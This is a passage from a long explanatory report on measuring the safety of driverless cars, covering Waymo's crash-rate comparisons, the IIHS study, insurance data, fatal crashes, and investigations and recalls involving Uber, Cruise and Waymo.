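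Waymo deals with this by focusing on crashes that both systems record fairly reliably, namely those that injure someone, set off an airbag, or cause a serious injury or death. For injury crashes, it also divides the human rate by 0.68 to account for the missing 32%. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

The human and driverless miles must also come from similar driving conditions. Waymo publishes its rider-only miles, those driven with no human driver in the car, and takes human mileage from public traffic estimates for the same counties. It excludes freeways from both because its cars have driven few miles on them. Crash rates also vary within a city, so Waymo weights the human rate by where its own cars drive. If a tenth of its miles are in one district, that district's human crash rate gets a tenth of the weight in the benchmark. Waymo cannot adjust for time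 of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

A subtler mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. The second figure is the right comparison for a robotaxi fleet, because the operator counts every crash involving one of its cars. A fleet that crashed as often as everyone else would seem to crash about 1.7 times as often if it were compared with the first figure.

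### From 7 million to 271 million miles

Waymo researchers published the first large comparison in 2024. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million miles up to October 2023. Waymo's cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% lower than the human benchmark of 2.80, though later papers often cite the study for a figure of 80%. Their rate of police-reported crashes was 2.1 per million miles, 55% lower than the human benchmark of 4.68. When the researchers included crashes with the smallest property damage, only three of six comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement, and they advised caution because nobody knows how many such crashes human drivers fail to report.

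A rate of 0.41 per million miles over 7.14 million miles is about three crashes. With so few crashes, random variation alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from 56% to 97%.

The next study covered eight times as many miles, enough to separate the crashes by type. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, sorted crashes from 56.7 million miles into eleven groups. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury-causing collisions with other vehicles per mile than human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Intersection crashes that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, and Waymo's cars were not significantly worse than human drivers in any of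 the eleven groups.

Waymo has since updated the figures every few months, and the percentages have hardly moved. Over the 170 million miles to December 2025, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. In the latest update, which runs to June 2026, the reductions are 82% and 95%. Waymo draws its confidence intervals only as bars on charts, but its published reductions imply the crash counts, and the counts give approximate intervals if the human rate is treated as exact:

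| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo and human rates per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 and 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 and 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 and 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

Chance is no longer a plausible explanation for any of these differences, but it still matters in results for single cities. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that, in an earlier version of this result, human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the 5.4 million miles Waymo had driven there, while Waymo had none. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none 30% of the time.

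The reduction in injury crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with a benchmark for human drivers, varies by crash type. The cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404 or about that number, and 7 with pedestrians, against an expected 93. Front-to-rear injury crashes were 48% below the benchmark (88 against 169), a smaller reduction, so they now make up almost half of the cars' injury crashes. For airbag crashes, Waymo reports no significant difference in head-on collisions (9 against 13) or secondary crashes (19 against 30).

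In most front-to-rear crashes involving a Waymo, the other vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed the company's reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of the 78, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those 48 the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. Improving the computer's driving can do little to prevent such crashes, which may be why the overall reduction has stayed at 82% while the fleet has grown greatly.

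### An independent count

Waymo's employees wrote all the studies in this series. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Merging duplicates, which existed partly because two companies often had to report the same crash, left 977 incidents. The researchers then removed incidents that happened off public roads, involved a person driving the car, or were not really crashes. This left 736 incidents from all operators.

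The researchers read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered yes for 80 incidents and maybe for 79. They counted both groups, which together make up 22% of all the incidents.

Driverless Waymos accounted for 64 of the 159. They had driven about 50 million miles in four cities, so their rate was 1.28 per million miles. That was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles for human drivers in the same urban areas and years, also excluding freeways.

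If the same fleet drove the same miles again, it would probably not have exactly 64 crashes. The exact 95% Poisson interval for the long-run average is 49.3 to 81.7 crashes, or 0.99 to 1.64 per million miles. A count of 64 would not be surprisingly high or low for any average in this range. At the human rate, the fleet would have had about 203 crashes, far above this range, so the true reduction is probably between 60% and 76%. This agrees with the interval Teoh and colleagues publish. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's own miles gives 192 expected crashes and a reduction of 67%, so the result does not depend on the mix of cities.

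The same calculation for each city gives much wider intervals:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo rate per million (95% interval) | Human rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 (0.75 to 1.56) | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 (1.01 to 2.30) | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 (0.43 to 2.53) | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 (0.44 to 13.0) | 3.48 |

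Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% to 4% above the human rate, but that estimate is based on only two crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

Small counts also make the study's estimates for individual crash types uncertain. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle in two of the 64 crashes, 91% less often per mile than human drivers. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo in 13 two-vehicle crashes, a rate 40% below the human one, but the interval runs from 65% below to 3% above. This result gives no sign that the cars' braking makes other drivers more likely to hit them from behind. There were only three cyclist crashes, so the data were compatible with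 anything from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times it.

The weak point of the method is the researchers' judgement about what people would report. They rejected 308 driverless Waymo incidents as too minor. Waymo's rate would equal the human rate only if about 139 of these, or 45%, belonged in the count. The researchers checked their judgement against signs of police involvement in the federal files, and found them in 68% of the incidents they had judged reportable, 42% of the uncertain ones and 16% of the rejected ones. This is doubtful evidence for their view that the count is, if anything, too high, because the rejected group is so large that 16% of it is a lot of crashes. If the same percentages hold for driverless Waymos, police were involved in about 83 incidents rather than 64. The reduction would then be 59%, which is smaller but does not change the conclusion.

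### Why the choice of human benchmark matters

San Francisco is where the independent study and Waymo's own data differ most. Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer crashes there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap comes from counting different things, but much of it comes from the human benchmark. This can be seen by taking the human injury-crash rates in the IIHS study, applying Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, and setting the result beside Waymo's benchmark:

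| City | IIHS human rate, injury crashes per million miles | The same rate divided by 0.68 | Waymo's human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles the two benchmarks are nearly the same, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high as the IIHS figure. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, and dense districts have more crashes. Weighting by location is better in principle, since a car in the city centre should be compared with other cars there, but it makes the result depend heavily on a model of where people drive and crash. Waymo (2025) also acknowledges in its release notes that police-reported crash rates in California are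 hard to compare with those elsewhere.

If the IIHS rates, corrected for unreported crashes, replace Waymo's benchmarks in all four cities, Waymo's cars have 68% fewer injury crashes instead of 82%. Without that correction, they have 53% fewer. These figures are rough because the IIHS rates are from 2021 to 2024 and most of Waymo's miles are more recent. The size of Waymo's advantage thus depends a good deal on disputable choices, but it remains large even with the least favourable of them.

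### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports or federal crash files. They also help show who was responsible, because a liability claim seeks payment from the party accused of causing the harm. Most crashes in which someone runs into a stationary Waymo should therefore produce no successful claim against the company.

The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo have published two such studies. The first covered 3.8 million miles and compared Waymo with human drivers from the same postal areas. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims and no bodily-injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance pricing, reports that the second study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims.

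Waymo's cars are new, while the human benchmark includes old cars without modern safety equipment. The second study therefore also compared Waymo with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have features such as automatic emergency braking. These drivers had only slightly fewer claims than the general population, and Waymo's reductions against them were still 86% and 90%.

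Waymo took part in both studies, and outsiders cannot easily repeat them because insurers' claims data are not public. Still, a reporting bias in the police databases could not have produced these results, and unrelated errors in two data sources would be unlikely to favour Waymo by about the same amount.

### Deaths

At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet with that death rate would have a 5.2% chance of driving that far without a death, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is below the national rate.

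Driverless cars have been involved in fatal crashes. On 19 January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of traffic in San Francisco and killed one person. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. According to a summary on SegmentFault, the Waymo had stopped at a red light when the other car ran into it from behind. In September 2025 a motorcyclist died in Tempe, Arizona. Waymo's report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes a Waymo slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when the motorcycle hit the car from behind. Boing Boing (2025) reported that the rider fell into the road, where another car struck him and drove off.

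There may be fatal crashes besides these two. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), an AI-written summary of press coverage, mentions a fatal collision without describing it, so it could be one of the two or another crash. Waymo's own data imply only three crashes with serious or fatal injuries up to June 2026, two in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area. Its comparison therefore contains at most three fatal crashes, unless Waymo was still missing a police report.

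Neither of the two known crashes looks like the Waymo's fault, but both must stay in the count because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were hit while waiting at a red light. Counting only the deaths a Waymo caused would require a human benchmark limited to deaths the driver caused.

Two deaths are too few for a useful comparison with the national benchmark, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer deaths in this distance 43% of the time. The national figure is also the wrong comparison. It includes freeways, and it counts each death once no matter how many vehicles were in the crash, whereas a fleet's record includes every fatal crash that any of its cars was in.

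The IIHS study allows a better comparison. Human drivers in the four urban areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeways, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles, which is twice the national death rate. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. A fleet with the same risk would have two or fewer fatal crashes 6% of the time, and three or fewer 15% of the time.

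The evidence thus suggests fewer fatal crashes than human drivers have, with 85% confidence if the count is three and 94% if it is two. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to claim a result for deaths, and it reports them only together with serious injuries.

Combining them can hide a difference in the share of crashes that are fatal. Among human drivers, roughly one in ten crashes in the combined category is fatal. If both known deaths are among Waymo's three crashes in that category, its share is two in three. Waymo's numbers are tiny, and the human share comes from two different data sets, but a 95% reduction in the combined category still does not justify expecting 95% fewer deaths. If six fatal crashes were expected, two would be a 67% reduction, with a very wide margin of error. Crashes in which a speeding driver hits a stationary car from behind may remain after the computer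 has avoided most others, because the stationary car can do little to prevent them.

### Objections to the comparison

The average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car "safe", but they consider it legitimate to ask how the cars compare with the way people really drive. Waymo adds that calculating a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers would require knowing how many miles they drive, which nobody records. On Waymo's figures, however, its advantage would disappear only if the injury benchmark were 5.6 times too high. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs.

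Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Leaving out freeways does not correct for this difference, because many other roads also have high speed limits. Waymo's weighting by location probably corrects for some of it. Darkness may bias the comparison against Waymo, because 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, and crash rates are higher late at night. No one can calculate the net effect without mileage by speed limit and hour. The comparison also does not show how the cars perform in snow, which is rare in all five cities.

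Driverless cars are often empty, so fewer people can be injured when they crash. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo car had no passengers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the effect of empty cars across all operators. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless cars' more serious crashes, compared with 66% for human drivers. Among crashes in which the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44%. Empty cars explain about 42% of the gap with human drivers, though cars with passengers may also drive different routes at different times.

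This weakens the injury comparison, but Waymo's cars also have 82% fewer airbag crashes, the same reduction as for injuries. Empty cars could not have produced that result, because an airbag goes off whether or not anyone is sitting behind it. However, empty trips add traffic, and Teoh and colleagues point out that this could reduce or even reverse the benefit for the population as a whole.

The hardest objection to answer is that Waymo supplies the data. Its researchers published their main studies in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the list of crashes and the mileage behind the company's figures. The law requires companies to report crashes, and NHTSA can act against a company that leaves some out. But no law requires Waymo to publish its mileage, and even the IIHS study relies on the company's figures for it. If the true mileage were 10% lower, all the crash rates would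 be 11% higher. An error of that size would hardly matter, but no outsider has audited the mileage used in any of these studies.

Waymo also writes the crash descriptions that independent researchers read, and Jang found a sign that the wording can affect judgments about a crash. He had a language model read the descriptions and decide which vehicle had struck the other. According to the recorded points of contact, the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as such in only 7 of them. Even when the model was instructed to use only the geometry of the contact, its answers tended to match the operator's account. Human readers may be less easily influenced, but Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of text to judge who was the main contributor to a crash.

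### Harms the crash rates leave out

Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car, because police databases do not list vehicles that made no contact. This is necessary for a fair comparison, but it excludes crashes that a driverless car causes without contact. Understanding AI reports that in October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not equipped to drive on, near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. A car swerving around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison excludes this crash both because it happened on a freeway and because nothing touched the Waymo.

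Some harms involve no crash. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that such incidents rarely appear in the federal data. If a patient dies because an ambulance came late, no crash database will connect the death with the car. There is also no human benchmark, because nobody counts how often ordinary drivers block ambulances. The problem might be small compared with hundreds of avoided injuries, but crash rates cannot show whether it is.

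Another limitation is that the record pools every version of the software. Waymo says dividing the miles would weaken the statistics, and it relies on its internal release process to judge new versions. The fleet now drives about 17 million miles a month. Human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars would have about 11 at their usual rate. If an update made the car as dangerous as a human driver, a month of crash reports would make that obvious, but dozens of people would have been hurt by then. If an update doubled the rate of serious crashes, which is now very low, a month of driving would most likely include none. Counting the 271 million miles towards next month's version therefore still needs the separate confidence in the update that Zhao and colleagues' method requires.

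### Companies that publish no mileage

No comparable figures exist for other American operators. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) states that Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage but other companies do not, which makes it "impossible to know how common it is for their vehicles to crash".

In the federal crash files, Teoh and colleagues found 10 police-reportable crashes for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and 50 for Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023. Of Cruise's 50 crashes, 41 happened without a driver in the car. These counts cannot be judged without the distance driven, because the same number of crashes would be a good record over 50 million miles but a terrible one over 5 million. Tesla presents the same problem. Miles driven with its driver-assistance features cannot stand in for driverless miles, because a person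 supervises the car and prevents some crashes.

To avoid relying on mileage, Jang compared the mix of crash types in federal reports from all operators with the mix in a national sample of police-reported human crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving only one vehicle was also much smaller. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind.

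This fits what Waymo's crash rates show, but it is weak evidence about other companies. Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes in the comparison, and a company could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still have far too many of them. Companies also record the driver of a driverless car differently: Waymo enters "none", while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects only the crashes marked "none" could mistake them for a sample of the industry, although 455 of the 456 are Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require every operator to report its miles by month and location, separately for driverless and supervised driving. That would probably teach the public more about these companies than any refinement of the statistics.

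### Why disengagements are a poor substitute

Companies that test with a safety driver also report disengagements. California has collected these reports for years, and people have often used them to rank companies. Zhao and colleagues' reasons for not judging safety by disengagements apply even more strongly to such rankings. A company that tells its safety drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if the two cars drive identically. Testing on empty suburban roads will also produce fewer disengagements than testing in a city centre.

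Once a safety driver disengages the system by braking, no one can observe whether the computer would have braked half a second later or hit the pedestrian. In the IIHS data on police-reportable crashes, the automated car was the striking vehicle in 1 of 41 cases with a safety driver in the car and no remote operator, compared with 11 of 64 cases among driverless Waymos. This difference is consistent with safety drivers preventing many of the crashes in which the computer would have driven into something, but the comparison is loose because the groups differ in company, place and date.

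Fully driverless cars produce no disengagements of this kind, since there is nobody in the car to take over. The measure is therefore unavailable once safety depends on the computer alone. Before then, disengagements are much more useful for identifying situations that engineers should examine than as a count.

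## What individual failures and investigations show

Crash rates measure how often a fleet crashes, but finding out why requires examining individual failures. In the United States, two federal bodies do much of this work in public. NHTSA can demand a company's internal records and oversees recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. Companies also hire their own investigators.

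One accident cannot give a failure rate, but it can reveal a mechanism.

### The Uber death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car was a modified Volvo with an experimental driving system, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's final report on the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

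The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive, but never classified her consistently. *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, reports that her label alternated rapidly between "other" and "vehicle", then changed to "bicycle", "unknown" and "bicycle" again. Each new label made the software restart its prediction of her path, so it never had a reliable one. The message points out that this design could not accommodate a rule to avoid anything on a collision course, whatever it was.

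About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Rappler reports that the software then suppressed hard braking and steering, to avoid erratic manoeuvres, and sounded an alert. The safety driver had been looking away from the road for at least five seconds. Police found that she had probably been streaming a television show, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Uber's policy was to spot-check its drivers, but it could not give the NTSB records showing whether or when it had checked their phone use.

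Investigators could trace the software's labels and the timing of its decisions in more detail than Uber's supervision of its staff. The labels were enough to locate one fault. The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software discarded its record of her movement whenever it changed her label. Engineers can change that rule without understanding the classifier, but a list of the classifier's outputs doesn't explain why it kept switching labels.

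Uber suspended its tests and resumed them several months later. It assured the NTSB that new technology would recognise pedestrians correctly, but a developer's assurance is weak evidence that the fault was fixed.

### The Cruise dragging in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

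Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the three errors Exponent found. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. As a result, the car carried on when it should have made an emergency stop, even though its sensors had registered the first collision.

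Cruise also hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to review its dealings with regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. The lawyers quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported nothing about those at General Motors. Koopman (2024) based his analysis on the two published documents: a 109-page legal report, much of it about who knew what and when, and an 86-page technical report with redactions.

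California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one reason the state gave was that the company had not disclosed, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that its car dragged the woman it hit. An investigator relying on an account that left this out would have believed that the car hit her and stopped. Cruise ended driverless operation that month, so there was no later driverless driving to show whether a repair had worked.

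### Waymo and the school buses

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a Waymo in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter demanding data from Waymo, the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped school bus near children getting off, and turned left around the bus.

Waymo gave its explanation in December, in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the notice a manufacturer files with NHTSA when it recalls vehicles. The cars had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to make room.

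The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update. A change in one part of the software made a courtesy feature in another part hazardous, so the miles driven with earlier versions were no evidence about this fault. Zhao and colleagues' method allows for harmful updates of this kind.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. In October, its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and traced the behaviour to this mechanism. The company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It reported 12 citations and no collisions. To explain how it checked the repair, Waymo wrote only "following successful validation" and did not describe the tests.

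The school district in Austin, Texas, complained of 19 violations by its own count since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). At that rate, two weeks of school would bring three violations on average, and the chance of seeing none would be only 5%. Two weeks without a violation would therefore have been good evidence of an improvement, provided the cars met as many buses as before. But the district recorded five violations after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo assured it that the updates were in place. Some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the update, since the rollout lasted until 17 November.

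The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers passed the same bus. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports that the NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to its investigation.

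In November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall has fixed the defect, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the total number of incidents is not public, and that opening a query does not mean NHTSA has reached a finding.

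The word "most" is hard to interpret without that total. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair was complete, while the period after the repair lasted nearly a year, so most of the incidents could have come later even if the rate had fallen considerably. The later incidents do show that the recall did not end the behaviour. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, but citations don't capture every event, since the first one in Waymo's own chronology did not lead to a citation.

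### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the crash from footage recorded by a school surveillance camera and the car's cameras. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane and ran into the road between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo, which was empty and travelling at 17 miles per hour, braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries.

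The speed limit was 25 miles per hour, but a 15-mile-per-hour zone had ended only about 40 feet before the crash site, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 miles per hour. NHTSA (2026) also noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. This case differs from the school-bus incidents because the car may have done exactly what its designers intended, and investigators have to decide whether that was cautious enough.

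Waymo says the car slowed from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour before the impact, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. If so, it had lost about seven-eighths of its kinetic energy. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed. As of September 2026, the agency had not published a probable cause for this crash or for the Austin incidents.

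### Flooded lanes and freeway construction

Two more recalls followed in 2026. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. The road was in San Antonio, according to The Next Web (2026). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars.

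Waymo left the field for the cause blank. Its interim remedy was to keep cars off faster roads when and where the flood risk was high, using weather controls and map changes. This narrows the operational design domain without correcting the decision to drive on, so it works only as well as Waymo can predict floods. Waymo could apply it without first understanding the model, and did so on the day of the incident. NHTSA (2026) marked the recall "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report. Waymo was still developing the final remedy in May and does not appear to have published one since.

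The other recall, of 3,871 cars, came after two groups of incidents on freeways. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars recognized and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

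The April measures evidently did not cover the May situation. Engineers had dealt with planned closures and ramp signs, but the next failures involved cones beside an open lane. This fits Koopman's warning about fixing rare hazards one at a time.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and started to resume freeway trips on 25 June. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June. It improves recognition of construction zones, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo did not publish how it tested the update. A few weeks without a failure would prove less here than in Austin, because the failures came in bursts, with five on one day and seven on another. The cars might only have met no similar construction during those weeks.

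### The same fault in every car

In all three recall reports, Waymo estimates that 100% of the affected vehicles have the defect. Unlike one human driver's misunderstanding of the rule about school buses, an error in shared software can make thousands of cars break the rule from the day of an update. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is why seven cars could enter the same kind of construction zone in a single day. It also limits what can be proved with a large fleet, because the cars collect miles quickly but are all copies of one driver, not thousands of independent ones.

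A shared fault is also easier to repair. Waymo owns all its cars, so it does not have to wait for owners to visit a dealer, and in November 2025 it updated the whole fleet in 12 days. It finished the repair more than three weeks before it filed the school-bus recall. Recalls of this kind are mainly a public record of a change the company has already made, and the recall form has no field for test results. Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo favours further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

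These faults did not show up in Waymo's good crash record. The comparison with human drivers counts only crashes, and only those on non-freeway roads, so it excludes both the school-bus violations and the freeway incidents. The August 2025 release had also passed whatever checks Waymo makes before releasing new software.

### Whether readable outputs helped

The Tempe crash is the clearest case in which readable labels helped investigators. The NTSB's timeline depends on labels such as "vehicle" and "bicycle". If the system had passed only unlabelled numbers from its sensors to its brakes, investigators could still have established that it braked too late, but they would have found it much harder to discover that it had restarted its predictions.

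The question to the remote assistant was similarly useful in Austin, because it showed what the software was uncertain about, and the answer showed who made the mistake. In the San Antonio flood, Waymo could report that the car had detected the water, so the fault lay somewhere after detection. For the construction zones, Waymo wrote that the cars had given other hazards too much priority "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. These faults need different repairs. Waymo may know which applied to which car, but the public report does not separate them.

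NHTSA evidently considers such outputs necessary. In its letter about the school buses, it asked Waymo for video alongside the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. If these did not make the behaviour "fully interpretable", Waymo had to add views of whatever else had influenced the decision. NHTSA also asked for every relevant test and software change, and for the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. With that number, it could calculate a violation rate per encounter. A company that does not answer fully risks penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

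The public record does not show how useful Waymo's answers were. In the public copy of a similar reply about Santa Monica, the space after "Response 5", where Waymo was to give details of each incident, is empty. The documents also do not describe any investigation that failed because a model was unreadable. None of them concerns a car driven by a pure end-to-end model, so they cannot show how much harder it would be to investigate one.

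### Selection and mistaken causes

Public investigations over-represent failures that happen near cameras, children or journalists. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media, and the Austin bus carried cameras to film drivers who ignore its stop arms. A Waymo that breaks another traffic rule on an empty street may leave no evidence outside the company.

Individual failures are hard to compare with human behaviour. Austin's school district has reported thousands of stop-arm violations in a year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet (2026). But human drivers meet far more school buses than Waymos do, and nobody can tell which group is worse without knowing how many encounters each had.

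Even a careful account of a cause may change. In 2018, Just Auto wrote that, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings on the Tempe crash, the software recognised the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before the impact and was not designed to alert the safety driver. In the later account, the time was 1.2 seconds and there was an audible alert. Retellings add further errors. Luu read five news stories about the Cruise investigation and suspected that four of the writers had not read the report.

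Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the company updated the software to fix the fault. Its explanation of the fault was specific and plausible, and may well be correct for the incidents it described. But either the update did not fully remove that cause, or other causes led to the same behaviour, as the remote assistant's wrong answer did in January. An explanation that fits past failures may not account for later ones, so engineers have to test it by removing the suspected cause and putting the car in the same situation again. They cannot do this safely with a real bus carrying children.

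## Simulation and track tests that make rare events frequent

In a simulator, engineers can put a car behind the same stopped school bus a thousand times, before and after a repair, without endangering a child. They can also make dangerous situations far more common than they are on the road. This helps them find failures and, under stricter conditions, estimate how often failures will happen in service. A test that is good at finding failures may be useless for estimating how often they will happen.

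### Turning a traffic situation into a test

A scenario describes a traffic situation with adjustable values. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the example of a cut-in, in which a car from the next lane moves in front of the self-driving car. They describe it by the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move over. The other car then keeps its speed and does not react, so these two values define the test completely.

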